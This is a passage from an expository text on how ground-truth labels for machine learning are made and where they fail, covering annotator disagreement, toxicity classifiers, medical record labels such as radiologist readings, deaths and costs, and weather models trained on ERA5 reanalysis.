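The estimates change because B and C agree on only 58% of comments, whereas two annotators who are each right 79% of the time and make unrelated mistakes should agree on about 67%. Accuracies of 95% for A and 70% for the others reproduce all the counts exactly. Dawid and Skene call the procedure slow but sure, and here the estimate of A's accuracy has reached only 90% after seven passes. By the end, A's label replaces the majority label on 110 comments. If the method's assumptions hold, about 950 of the 1,000 labels are then right, compared with 889 under majority voting.

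One assumption is that annotators' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed. If B and C had agreed with each other on 800 comments, and each had still agreed with A on 680, the same calculation would have estimated their accuracy at 89% and A's at 73%. B and C might agree that often because they are careful, or because they both misread irony in the same way. The method uses only agreement as evidence, so shared mistakes raise the estimated accuracy.

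The model also assumes that every comment has one true label, which nobody sees. This assumption is harder to check, because the calculation returns a label whether or not a true one exists. Even if A, B and C all gave considered opinions that they would defend, the final table would still list B and C as wrong on three comments in ten.

### Separating mistakes from differences of view

*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) traces disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context, and finds it even in tasks that seem objective. It criticises researchers who want to fix datasets by minimising disagreement, because doing so is likely to hide the causes. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), Chew, Eckman and colleagues use a model from survey research to try to distinguish the causes.

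A person who watches three hours of television a day might tell a survey two hours on one occasion and four on another. Survey researchers treat each answer as a true value plus an error. For labels, the true value $\mu_j$ belongs to the item $j$, and Chew and colleagues divide the error that annotator $i$ makes on occasion $t$ into parts:

$$\varepsilon_{ijt}=\beta_j+\rho_i+\sigma_{ijt}$$

The item's difficulty, $\beta_j$, would be high for a question about "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. The annotator's lasting tendency, $\rho_i$, may come from expertise or a strong prior belief, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is temporary noise, such as the effect of tiredness. These terms add up to a value on a hidden scale, which a standard statistical curve converts into the probability of a correct label.

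So far there is one truth for each item, as in Dawid and Skene's model. Chew and colleagues then let the truth differ from person to person:

$$\mu_{ij}=\mu_j+\delta_{ij}$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is a stable difference in how annotator $i$ interprets item $j$. If one annotator calls "You're being ridiculous" offensive on two occasions and another calls it inoffensive both times, neither has made a mistake by their own standard.

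A single round of labels can't show whether an annotator's unusual answer reflects a personal truth or a lasting bias, since either would produce the same label. VariErr, a dataset for natural language inference, provides more evidence. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They also explained each label in writing. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense, including their own, without knowing who had written which.

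Chew and colleagues analysed the results in three ways. First, they counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus. Second, they counted it as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. Third, they modelled who accepted whose labels. The table gives the variation from each source as a standard deviation on a log-odds scale, where a difference of 0.7 doubles the odds and 1.2 more than triples them.

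| Source of variation | Error against the consensus | Error by the annotator's own later judgement | Acceptance of each other's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Annotator who gave the label | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| Annotator who judged it | – | – | 1.08 |
| Pairing of the two | – | – | 0.48 |

Errors measured against the consensus varied more between items than between annotators. When the standard was each annotator's own later judgement, errors varied widely between annotators and hardly at all between items. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of an error against the consensus, but annotators were somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on them. The higher odds follow partly from the definition, because Chew and colleagues called an item ambiguous when the annotators had accepted more than one label for it. Features of the text, such as sentence length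 or shared words, explained almost nothing.

Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits personal truths better than a single shared truth, but the evidence looks more mixed. By their criterion, if truths are personal, much more variance should come from labellers, and from particular pairings of labeller and judge, than from items. In VariErr the variance from items is 0.94, compared with 0.23 from the pairings and 0.02 from the labellers. Only the variance from judges is larger, at 1.16, and that may just reflect how strict each judge is about explanations. These estimates are also based on four people, who accepted a typical label about 90% of the time.

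The measure of noise that changes from one occasion to the next is weaker still, because nobody labelled the sentences twice. Chew and colleagues instead scored each label against the consensus in two ways and treated the scores as two occasions. They describe their test as evidence of differing interpretations, not proof. Two annotators might accept each other's labels because they share a shortcut, such as relying too much on words that appear in both sentences.

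The test is still useful for deciding what to do next. Chew and colleagues recommend clearer instructions if most of the disagreement comes from the items, and keeping each annotator's answers and training on them if most of it comes from the annotators.

### Scoring toxicity classifiers against individual people

Voting hides the most disagreement when the answer is yes or no, because a comment that three of five people call toxic gets the same label as one that all five do. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured how much this overstates the performance of classifiers that filter online comments. They used a dataset from Google's Jigsaw unit of 1.8 million comments, each labeled by 4 to 10 annotators.

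They wanted to compare the classifier with each person's settled opinion, excluding slips, so they defined a *primary label* as the answer a person would give most often if asked about the same comment repeatedly. Some Jigsaw annotators had rated a comment more than once. If people depart from their primary label with probability $f$, two answers from the same person will differ with probability $2f(1-f)$, since exactly one must be a departure. Among comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, repeated answers differed 29.1% of the time, so $f$ is about 17.6%.

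Gordon and colleagues then corrected the votes by running the formula for randomly flipped wolf and dog labels in reverse. For a comment with 60% toxic votes, the share of people whose settled opinion is "toxic" comes to

$$\frac{0.6-0.176}{1-2\times0.176}\approx 0.65$$

People's slips had made opinion look more divided than it was, but a large division remained.

The team scored a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label, which makes it perfect on the usual test. Against individual people's primary labels, its precision was 0.77 and its recall 0.49. When the majority called a comment toxic, about 77% of people agreed, and about half of all individual "toxic" labels were on comments that the majority considered harmless.

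Competitions for such classifiers often use a measure called ROC AUC, the chance that a toxic comment gets a higher score than a harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5. On this measure, the imaginary classifier fell from 1 to 0.73, and a real one, built to a popular design from a public competition, fell from 0.97 to 0.73.

The fall was much smaller on questions with clearer answers. A majority-label classifier still had an accuracy of 99.7% at identifying the sense of a word in a sentence, and 91.1% at naming everyday objects in photographs. Its accuracy was 79.5% at rating web pages for adult content, and only 62.6% at judging whether articles were credible, though that dataset had just 50 articles.

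The apparent size of the fall depends on the method. For datasets without repeated ratings, Gordon and colleagues estimate slips by predicting each annotator's answers from those of similar annotators. On the Jigsaw comments, this gave 0.81 instead of 0.73. When they tested the correction on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, it closed only about a third of the gap in ROC AUC between single ratings and settled opinions.

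Gordon and colleagues' imaginary classifier outputs only yes or no. One that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would reach a higher ROC AUC, so they are wrong to describe the imaginary classifier's ROC AUC as the highest possible. *Venire* (2024) found a smaller gap with a different model and different comments, 0.92 against majority labels and 0.88 against individual raters' labels. A gap does seem to exist, but the drop to 0.73 is partly due to how Gordon and colleagues set up the comparison.

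Their method also treats any consistent answer as an opinion. If an annotator misreads the same idiom every time, the misreading becomes that annotator's primary label, and the classifier is marked wrong for disagreeing with it.

### Predicting the spread of answers, or choosing whose answers count

Designers can train on all the annotators' answers instead of the majority label. Under log loss, the best predictor then gives the share of annotators who chose each label, as it did with the 70 As and 30 Bs. That share was an unwanted by-product when the disagreement came from mistakes, but it may be what the designer wants to know when the disagreement comes from differences of opinion.

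A classifier's probabilities do not describe people's opinions unless someone has fitted them to do so. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested a toxicity model on 142,658 comments without training it on their labels. When the model gave comments a 97% probability of being toxic, an average of only 49% of people agreed that they were toxic. Rescaling the model's outputs reduced the mismatch but did not remove it.

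The standard check on such probabilities measures calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. This can make matters worse because the check counts the majority label as right. If 60% of people find each of 100 comments toxic, the majority label is "toxic" for all 100. A model that outputs 0.6 each time then looks far too hesitant, while one that outputs 1 looks perfect. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) advises against using the check in such cases.

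Gordon and colleagues object that even a perfect prediction of the spread of opinion leaves a decision to make. A website has to remove a comment or leave it up, and if opinion is split 60 to 40, four people in ten will think the decision wrong whatever probabilities the model gave. But the website can use the spread to choose who decides. *Venire* is a design for sending a comment to a panel when moderators would probably disagree about it. Predicting disagreement is harder than predicting toxicity, however, and *Venire* scored 0.74 at telling contested comments from uncontested ones.

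The remaining option is to specify whose answers count. Kucharski gives the example of an investment firm that trains a model to read the news as its own economist does. The economist may be wrong about the economy, but the model's target is clear. A dataset with many annotators also reflects the judgements of particular people, even if nobody meant it to. The 82 GoEmotions raters were all native English speakers from India, while Reddit's users are disproportionately young men. Demszky and colleagues cite earlier work in which Indian and American judgements of emotion had largely the same structure, but still list the raters' background among the dataset's possible biases.

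For hate speech, the choice of annotators matters more. Gordon and colleagues cite research in which feminist activists, anti-racist activists and amateurs each labelled the same material differently. Taking a majority vote among whoever does the labelling therefore also means choosing whose answers count, and designers face the same choice when they train a chatbot on people's preferences.

### Whether ground truth is found or made

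Dawid and Skene treat a label as a fallible measurement, like a thermometer reading. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) directly states the same view, that a text contains signs of a true but hidden property, which the classifier should identify. Researchers need not treat the human labels as definitive. Where experts reasonably disagree, researchers can report how often the person and the classifier both assign a positive label, without implying that the person was right.

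Jaton spent 30 months working among AI teams. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that people construct ground-truth datasets deliberately, which makes the datasets "limited and arbitrary". Högberg and colleagues say the same of every ground truth, including those that come from instruments, because different choices would have produced a different one. They think treating experts as neutral sensors doesn't avoid this, because physicians disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements.

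As a claim about datasets, this is hard to dispute, and the choices can have lasting consequences. Högberg and colleagues point to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose makers shrank the images to 28 by 28 pixels because computers in the 1990s were slow. Classifiers trained on it still cannot classify the original full-size images.

But the title of their paper also denies that any ground truth is "an objective truth", and the argument from different choices does not establish this by itself, because a dataset could have been different without the facts being different. To test whether the facts depend on the dataset too, one can keep the question fixed, imagine that the dataset's makers had chosen differently, and ask whether the right answer would change.

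If the field guide had listed a poisonous mushroom as edible, the dataset would have been different, but the mushroom would still have made the forager ill. Högberg and colleagues rely on the same distinction between label and fact when they write that some "genuinely fresh" craters on Mars probably got the label "not fresh". They assume that a crater's age does not depend on the catalogue. Kucharski uses the example of an ox at a livestock show, which Francis Galton reported in 1907. Visitors guessed its weight, and their average guess was 1,197 pounds. The ox weighed 1,198 pounds, and would have weighed the same whatever they guessed.

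"Poisonous" and "fresh" are human categories, as a constructionist could point out, and someone has to decide how ill a mushroom must make people, or how recent a crater must be. Once they have decided, though, the answer for a particular mushroom or crater no longer depends on them. Similarly, neither the finer nor the coarser scheme for Martian terrain is the one correct division of the planet, but a patch of sand labelled as bedrock is mislabelled under any scheme that separates the two. "Arbitrary" is also too strong a word for the choice between schemes, because one may be more useful for a landing than the other. Högberg and colleagues want researchers to build better ground truths, but judging which ones are better requires some standard outside the dataset.

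The test gives a different result for toxicity, and here the constructionists are largely right. Whether a comment is offensive depends on the people who read it, so no instrument could measure offensiveness without them. If a website replaced its annotators with people from another country or generation, the majority label for a comment could change without anyone having made a mistake. The two groups would be judging what offends different people, rather than measuring one hidden property more or less accurately, so the choice of annotators helps determine what the question is.

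The measurement view still holds in a narrower form. Designers choose which population's opinions to measure, but they don't decide what those opinions are. If they choose a website's adult users, the share of those users who would find a comment toxic is a fact that a panel can get wrong, either because the panel is small or because it was drawn from the wrong population.

Sometimes the procedure creates the fact. Kucharski mentions LIBOR, an interest rate that was an average of estimates submitted by banks. Traders worked hard to predict it, and for them the published figure was the right answer even if the banks had estimated badly. Different banks or another way of averaging would have produced a different right answer. A moderators' vote works the same way if a website's rules make it final.

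A designer can better tell which of these situations applies by asking whether any further evidence could show one of the annotators to be wrong than by asking whether they disagree. Two physicians can disagree about a tumour that a biopsy later identifies. Annotators can also agree and be wrong, as when all five misunderstand the same comment.

Whether "approval" is the correct label for the comment about September depends on what the label is supposed to record. The writer felt something and could have said what it was. Demszky and colleagues asked raters for something close to this, the emotions the writer expressed, but the raters saw neither the writer's name nor the forum where the comment appeared. Some of their disagreement probably came from guessing what the writer had been waiting for. The label could instead record how the comment strikes other readers, but five people are a very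 small sample for that. "Approval" is certain to be correct only as a record of the emotion that at least two of these five people picked.

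## Diagnoses, deaths and costs in medical records

A biopsy can settle a disagreement between two physicians about a tumour, but most diagnoses never get such a check. Hospitals keep records to treat patients and bill for their care, and a designer training a medical classifier has to work with what those records contain. The label may be a radiologist's reading of a scan, whether the patient died, or what the treatment cost. Even when these labels are accurate, they can differ from what a physician needs to know.

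### Radiologists' readings as labels

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed the radiology department of a large American hospital for 11 months in 2019 as senior radiologists decided whether to adopt five diagnostic tools. The radiologists had shortlisted the tools largely for their published scores, most of which were ROC AUCs (here, the chance that a tool ranks a diseased case above a healthy one). They then piloted the tools in their own department, using labels from their colleagues.

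| Tool | Developers' labels | Reported score | Hospital's labels in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from a hand X-ray | Average of three radiologists | 0.99 | Average of two radiologists |
| Outline of a brain tumour | One of four experts, checked by a neuroradiologist | 0.79 to 0.91 | One neuroradiologist |
| Chest X-ray triage | Four radiologists | 0.85 to 0.97 | Consensus of two radiologists |
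| Mammogram | Biopsy | 0.93 | Mostly one radiologist |
| Breast ultrasound | Biopsy, or a diagnosis a year later | 0.88 | Mostly one radiologist |

All five tools did worse than the radiologists had expected. One radiologist said of the brain tumour tool's outlines, "The segmentation is atrocious! It takes half the scalp with it." Lebovitz and colleagues report reactions like this instead of scores, so the size of the shortfall is unclear. The cause is also unclear, because the hospital tested the tools on different patients and with different labels from those the developers had used. The mammogram tool's developers had used biopsies, while the hospital relied mostly on one radiologist's opinion. A tool that detected cancer well could have scored badly in the pilot because it found tumours that the radiologist had missed.

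The radiologists soon began to doubt the labels too. To estimate a child's bone age, they match an X-ray to the closest image in an atlas. Different hospitals use different atlases, the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day, and no further test can settle who is right. One of the radiologists assessing the bone age tool admitted that she had no idea how good she and her colleagues were, and wondered whether their opinions were a sound way to train or test a machine. The team working on the tumour tool looked at one of its own reference outlines and found patches they did not trust. They began to question the hospital's standard protocol, because the outline had followed it.

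They also objected to the evidence behind the scores. In the mammogram study, radiologists read each image without the patient's earlier ones, so that they and the tool would have the same information. Comparing old and new images is so basic that skipping it with a real patient would count as malpractice. The tool's reported lead of 0.11 over radiologists is therefore hard to interpret. The ultrasound tool used only two cropped images of each lump, without clinical facts about the patient that the radiologists considered very important.

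Lebovitz and colleagues explain the radiologists' dissatisfaction by distinguishing "know-what", the conclusion a label records, from "know-how", the practices that lead to it. An unsure radiologist can order another kind of scan, ask a colleague, or check again after some months. These steps make it reasonable to act on an uncertain reading, and a label records none of them. A high score against expert labels showed that a tool could reproduce other experts' conclusions, but not how far the physicians could rely on those conclusions.

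Three of the tools went on to further exploration anyway. The radiologists considered their existing method of measuring brain tumours so poor that even an imperfect tool looked like an improvement, and they hoped the bone age tool would help them improve another uncertain method. The chest tool would only change the order in which they read X-rays, so they could tolerate false alarms. For the pilot, they had relabelled enlarged hearts as "normal", which changed how many cases the tool would move up the queue. The two breast tools stalled, although breast cancer is the only condition the five tools assessed for which a firm standard exists. The radiologists knew they needed biopsies or long-term follow-up to judge those tools, and they had too little of either.

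### Scores on scans that divide radiologists

Uncertain labels can also make a poor tool look as good as an expert. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain this with a simple model in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*. Suppose a share $p$ of radiologists would give the majority answer for a scan. Another radiologist with the same training, judging independently, will then match the majority label with probability $p$.

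If $p$ is 0.6 for each of 100 scans, that radiologist will match about 60 of the labels, and has roughly one chance in 60,000 of matching 80 or more. If $p$ is 0.9, the radiologist will match about 90. Someone who flips a coin will match about 50 in either case, so when $p$ is 0.6 the scores barely distinguish an expert from a guesser.

Elangovan and colleagues checked the model on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford. Five radiologists had independently recorded whether each X-ray showed each of 12 findings, and their majority answer served as the label. Three other radiologists who read the same X-rays had an average accuracy of 95% where all five had agreed, and 63% where only three had.

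The effect on a comparison with a machine is clearest for "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers. The machine is Gemini 3, a general-purpose model from late 2025 that accepts images.

| Agreement among the five | X-rays | Accuracy of other radiologists | Accuracy of Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| Four | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| Three | 50 | 67% | 62% |

The model trailed the five radiologists by 26 points on the X-rays they agreed about, but came within five points of them on the X-rays they disagreed about. A test made up mainly of disputed cases would have made the model look nearly as good as a radiologist at spotting a tube.

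Elangovan and colleagues give a more striking example, but the evidence for it is weaker. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 had an overall F1 score of 0.66, close to the radiologists' 0.68. On the 162 X-rays where all five agreed, Gemini 3 scored 0.35 and the radiologists 0.70, but only about six of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so the difference depends on very few patients. Their other dataset contains some 200,000 German mammograms. No additional radiologist had read these scans, so the team simulated a human reader by choosing at random among the readings that had determined the labels. This meant the simulated reader could not be wrong when the two original doctors agreed.

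The chest X-rays give good reason to report scores separately for each level of agreement among radiologists, particularly when the overall score is below 80%. But radiologists would most like help with the scans they disagree on, and for those scans another majority vote cannot show whether a model helps, though a CT scan or the patient's later course might.

### Deaths that treatment prevented

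A death is a much more certain label than a radiologist's opinion, but a system can still learn a misleading rule from records of deaths. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) retells a case from 1995. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team trying to help physicians decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. He trained a neural network to predict which patients would die, and it reached an AUC of 0.86. A second program, which learned readable rules from the same records, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

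Physicians suggested that the likely explanation was the extra care they gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma, whom they often admitted straight to intensive care. The treatment worked well enough that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The prediction was accurate for past patients, but a hospital that used it to set priorities would have given asthmatics lower priority and withheld the care that had kept them alive.

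The labels recorded deaths under the care each patient actually received, but the physicians wanted to know the risk of death if all patients received the same care. Tal blames this mismatch, which he calls *target specification bias*, and finds no reason to think that anyone miscounted the deaths. He argues that better labels cannot remove the bias, because nobody can observe how a patient would have fared under care they did not get.

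An invented example shows how treatment can reverse a ranking. A hospital has treated 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without asthma.

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death on an ordinary ward | 20% | 10% |
| Risk of death in intensive care | 5% | 4% |
| Share sent to intensive care | 90% | 10% |
| Recorded deaths per 1,000 | 65 | 94 |

Forty-five asthmatics die in intensive care and 20 on the ward, compared with 4 and 90 of the other patients. Asthmatics have a higher risk of death in either place, but their overall recorded death rate is about a third lower.

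Testing the model on other patients from the same hospital would not expose the problem. For asthmatics, predicting the recorded rate of 6.5% gives an average log loss of 0.24, while predicting the 20% they would face on the ward gives a worse 0.31. The test score therefore improves as training moves the model away from the number the physician wants.

Tal considers the objection that machine learning is not designed to predict imaginary situations, and that a model that fits the real world should count as accurate. He replies that this confuses the labels with the quantity people want to predict. But the objection has some force for other users. An official forecasting next year's pneumonia deaths, with treatment continuing as before, should want the recorded rates, even though the same data can be a misleading proxy for the physician.

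"The same care" must also be specified, because a physician with one intensive care bed needs to know how much each patient would gain from it. In the invented figures, intensive care lowers an asthmatic's risk by 15 percentage points and another patient's by 6. A patient who is also dying of something else might have a 60% risk on the ward and 58% in intensive care. That patient would gain the least from the bed, even though their risk is the highest under equal care. Tal allows for this when he says physicians may want to compare a patient's prospects under several treatments, which means estimating more than one risk.

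### Estimating a risk that nobody recorded

In the invented hospital, the remedy looks easy. Of the 100 asthmatics who stayed on the ward, 20 died, so an asthmatic's risk on the ward is 20%. But that calculation works only if the 100 were typical asthmatics. Let $D$ be 1 if a patient died, $A$ the care received and $X$ the facts on record, such as age and asthma. Let $D^{\text{ward}}$ be 1 if the patient would die when treated on the ward, whether or not that is where they went. The calculation assumes that

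$$\Pr(D^{\text{ward}}=1\mid X)=\Pr(D=1\mid A=\text{ward},\,X)$$

The left side is the intended target, but the records supply only the right side. Statisticians usually need several assumptions to treat the two as equal.

They have to assume that the records include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the patient's chance of survival. This is often doubtful, because physicians choose by looking at the patient and may see things the records omit. Suppose half of the asthmatics have mild pneumonia, with an 8% risk of death on the ward, and half have severe pneumonia, with a 32% risk. The average is still 20%. If physicians keep 90 mild and 10 severe cases on the ward, about 10 of those 100 patients will die, and asthmatics on the ward will appear to be in no more danger than anyone else.

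If the records include severity, an analyst can correct for this by calculating separate death rates for mild and severe cases on the ward, then weighting them by how common mild and severe pneumonia are among all asthmatics. This gives $0.5\times8\%+0.5\times32\%=20\%$. If physicians judged severity by eye and never wrote it down, the analyst cannot make this correction or tell from the data that it is needed.

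The analyst must also assume that patients of every kind had some chance of receiving each treatment. If every severe asthmatic had gone to intensive care, even many years of records would contain no evidence about how they do on the ward. A model would still produce an estimate by extrapolating from mild cases or from patients without asthma. Even with ten severe cases on the ward, the 32% figure would depend on about three deaths.

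Finally, "ward" and "intensive care" have to mean much the same treatment for every patient, and one patient's treatment must not affect another's survival. Intensive care can break both conditions, because a unit treats patients differently when it is full, and a bed given to one patient is unavailable to the next.

Tal takes the science of measurement as a model. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of all disturbance, which no laboratory can produce. Physicists vary the density of the atoms in a clock, estimate how it would tick at zero density, and include the uncertainty of that estimate in the clock's stated accuracy. The closest medical equivalent would be to assign treatments at random, but here that would mean withholding intensive care from asthmatics, so researchers rely on the assumptions above. Tal recommends readable models, statistical methods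 for causal questions, and physicians who can say which differences in treatment matter. He also wants designers to report accuracy with a margin for what they don't know about the intended target. The comparison with clocks makes medicine look a little better placed than it is, because physicists have a well-tested theory of how a clock responds to its surroundings.

Biopsies have this problem too. A pathologist can reliably identify skin cancer in a sample, but someone first has to decide to take the sample. Tal notes that physicians in the United States typically diagnose Black patients at a later stage, so early cancers in these patients may be scarce in the data. A classifier trained on biopsies learns which lesions physicians sampled and found to be cancerous, but a patient wants to know whether an unsampled lesion is cancerous.

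### Costs as a measure of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that affected millions of American patients. The program gave each patient a risk score and referred patients with high enough scores to their own physicians, who would consider enrolling them in a care programme. It was meant to predict each patient's need for care, but it predicted how much that care would cost. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

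Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes*, reanalysed data from that study. They did not have the commercial formula, so they built a score that ranked patients similarly (rank correlation 0.82). At the same score, Black patients had on average 0.96 more chronic conditions than white patients but about the same costs. An auditor who compared the scores only with costs would have found nothing wrong.

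The program lacked *construct validity*, meaning that its measure did not capture the quantity it was named for. A measure can correlate well with illness and still lack construct validity if something else affects it. Sicker patients generally do cost more, but access to care also raises a patient's costs without making the patient any sicker, and access differed between the two groups. A system trained on costs will therefore learn the difference in access as if it were a difference in illness. This error is systematic, like the wrong labels on dusk photographs.

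Obermeyer and colleagues proposed changing the label to a better proxy for health, which was possible because their data also included diagnoses and laboratory results. Boeschoten and colleagues first tried keeping cost as the label and correcting the predictions. They included race while fitting the model, then calculated every patient's score as if the patient were Black, so that two patients who differed only in race would get the same score. The gap fell from 0.96 chronic conditions to 0.58, a reduction of only about two fifths, because cost was still the target.

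But they also doubt that a new label would be enough. A count of chronic conditions leaves out how severe each one is and includes only diagnosed conditions. Removing the disparity in one measure of health does not guarantee removing it from the others.

### Combining several measures of health

Instead of choosing one label, Boeschoten and colleagues treated health as a *latent variable*, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that affects several things people do observe. They used eight: the number of chronic conditions, blood pressure, cholesterol, the severity of diabetes and of anaemia, a measure of kidney failure, total costs, and costs that better care might have avoided. In simplified form, their model is

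$$Z=\beta X+\gamma S+\zeta,\qquad Y_k=\lambda_k Z+\varepsilon_k$$

Here $Z$ is the patient's health, $X$ is the facts on record from an earlier period, and $S$ is the patient's race. Each $Y_k$ is one of the eight measures, $\lambda_k$ is how strongly it reflects health, and $\zeta$ and $\varepsilon_k$ are errors. A computer fits all the numbers at once, so that $Z$ accounts for how the eight measures rise and fall together. The patient's predicted $Z$ then replaces predicted cost as the risk score, which is again calculated as if every patient were Black.

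With this score, the gap in chronic conditions between Black and white patients fell to 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result is encouraging, but it is not an independent test of the score, because the number of chronic conditions was one of the eight measures used to define health. A stronger test would use a measure left out of the model, such as later emergencies.

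The method relies on agreement between measures, much as Dawid and Skene's relies on agreement between annotators, and both assume that errors are independent. Access to care could easily break this assumption. Someone who rarely sees a doctor will have low costs and few recorded diagnoses, and the model may score them as healthy because the two measures agree. Access to care has less effect on blood test results, at least for patients who have been tested.

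Boeschoten and colleagues also let a measure depend directly on race by adding a term $\delta_k S$ to its equation. At the same estimated level of health, white patients' costs were about 22% higher than Black patients'. The number of chronic conditions, an obvious alternative label, also differed markedly between the groups at equal estimated health, while kidney failure and avoidable costs differed much less. These estimates can help someone choose a label, but they require the analyst to assume, on medical grounds, that at least one of the eight measures works the same way for both groups. If all eight could differ by race, no data could distinguish a difference in health from a difference in how the measures record it.

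### The relative cost of missed disease and false alarms

Even a designer with ideal labels has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, because that can't be determined from medical records. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 people screened have cancer. One classifier labels everyone healthy, which makes it 99% accurate. Another flags 60 people, nine of whom have cancer. It misses one cancer and raises 51 false alarms, so it is only 94.8% accurate. The second classifier is better only if a missed cancer is more than about 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

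Philosophers call the risk of harm from a mistaken conclusion *inductive risk*. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, traces the idea to Richard Rudner, who pointed out in 1953 that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain. Scientists therefore have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Karaca argues that designers face the same decision while building a classifier, because the loss function sets a penalty for each kind of error. Counting all errors equally, as in the mushroom example, is also a judgement. For cancer, it means treating months of delayed treatment as no worse than an unnecessary follow-up test.

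The weights directly affect what a classifier does. If a patient has probability $p$ of having the disease, a missed case costs $c_m$ and a false alarm costs $c_f$, flagging the patient has the lower expected cost when

$$p>\frac{c_f}{c_m+c_f}$$

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the classifier should flag patients whose risk is above 50%. If a missed case is 19 times as bad, it should flag everyone above 5%. A designer can get the same result by building the weight into the training. If log loss counts each diseased patient 19 times, the best predictor outputs 0.5 for a patient with a 5% risk. A physician might easily mistake that output for the patient's probability of disease.

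Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decision to the people who have to act. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child and a veterinarian about to inoculate a monkey have the same evidence but very different reasons to worry about a mistake. If a scientist declared the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict would be wrong for one of them, whereas both could use a probability to make their own decision.

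Jeffrey's reply suits machine learning. A designer can train a classifier with ordinary log loss, check that its probabilities are accurate, and let each hospital set its own threshold. The hospital can publish the weight it gives to a missed case, and patients can argue about that weight without disputing anyone's scan. Karaca's argument is most convincing for classifiers that return only a verdict, which are his main examples. A hospital that triages chest X-rays and one that refers patients for surgery could use the same probabilities with different thresholds, whereas a single built-in verdict would have to favour one of them.

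The separation is harder to maintain at earlier stages. Heather Douglas, whose work Karaca draws on, pointed out that scientists also run inductive risks when they accept data and choose methods. Suppose, for example, that a cautious radiologist writes "suspicious" whenever she thinks the chance of cancer is above 5%. A classifier trained on her readings learns to predict when she would write "suspicious". It may give a lump a probability of 0.9 even though the chance of cancer is only 10%. If a hospital later changes the classifier's threshold, the probabilities will still reflect her view of how much caution is appropriate.

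Designers can reduce the problem by asking radiologists for probabilities instead of verdicts, or by using biopsies and follow-up where they exist. Whether a lump is cancer doesn't depend on how much anyone fears missing it, though the choice of threshold still isn't a medical fact. If the weight given to a missed cancer is stated and turns out to be wrong for a hospital's patients, staff can change it in an afternoon, but they would first have to discover a weight hidden in ten years of radiologists' readings.

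## Weather forecasts trained on another model's output

Most of the atmosphere has no thermometer in it, but a program that learns to forecast the world's weather needs a value for every point on a grid, at many heights, every few hours. The leading machine-learned forecasters were trained on values from *ERA5*, a reconstruction of the weather back to 1940 by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 is a *reanalysis*, which blends past observations with forecasts from a physical model, a program that solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Where observations are scarce, the physical model supplies most of the values.

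*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that Google DeepMind trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier. It then uses its own predictions as input until it has a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute in total. ECMWF built a similar forecaster, the AIFS. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes a version trained on ERA5 for the same years, then on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016 to 2023. An *analysis* is the same kind of blend as a reanalysis, made every few hours as the starting point for the next forecast. One reason for the second stage of training is that recent observations are denser and better, according to *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026).

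### Blending a forecast with a reading

Meteorologists call the blending *data assimilation*. Suppose the physical model's latest forecast for some place is 14 degrees, with an error variance (average squared error) of 1. A thermometer there reads 16, with an error variance of 3. The reading can have the larger variance even if the thermometer is good, because it measures one spot and the model works with averages over a wide square. The best estimate $x$ minimises

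$$J(x)=\frac{(x-14)^2}{1}+\frac{(x-16)^2}{3}$$

Dividing by the variances penalizes departures from the more reliable source more heavily. The slope is zero where $(x-14)+(x-16)/3=0$, which gives $x=14.5$. This blend lies a quarter of the way from the forecast to the reading, and its error variance is 0.75, lower than that of either source.

The calculation assumes that both errors average out to zero and are unrelated. If the model is always 2 degrees too cold at this place, the blend will be 1.5 degrees too cold on average, however many years of readings go into it. A network trained on the blend will learn the 1.5-degree error as part of the local climate.

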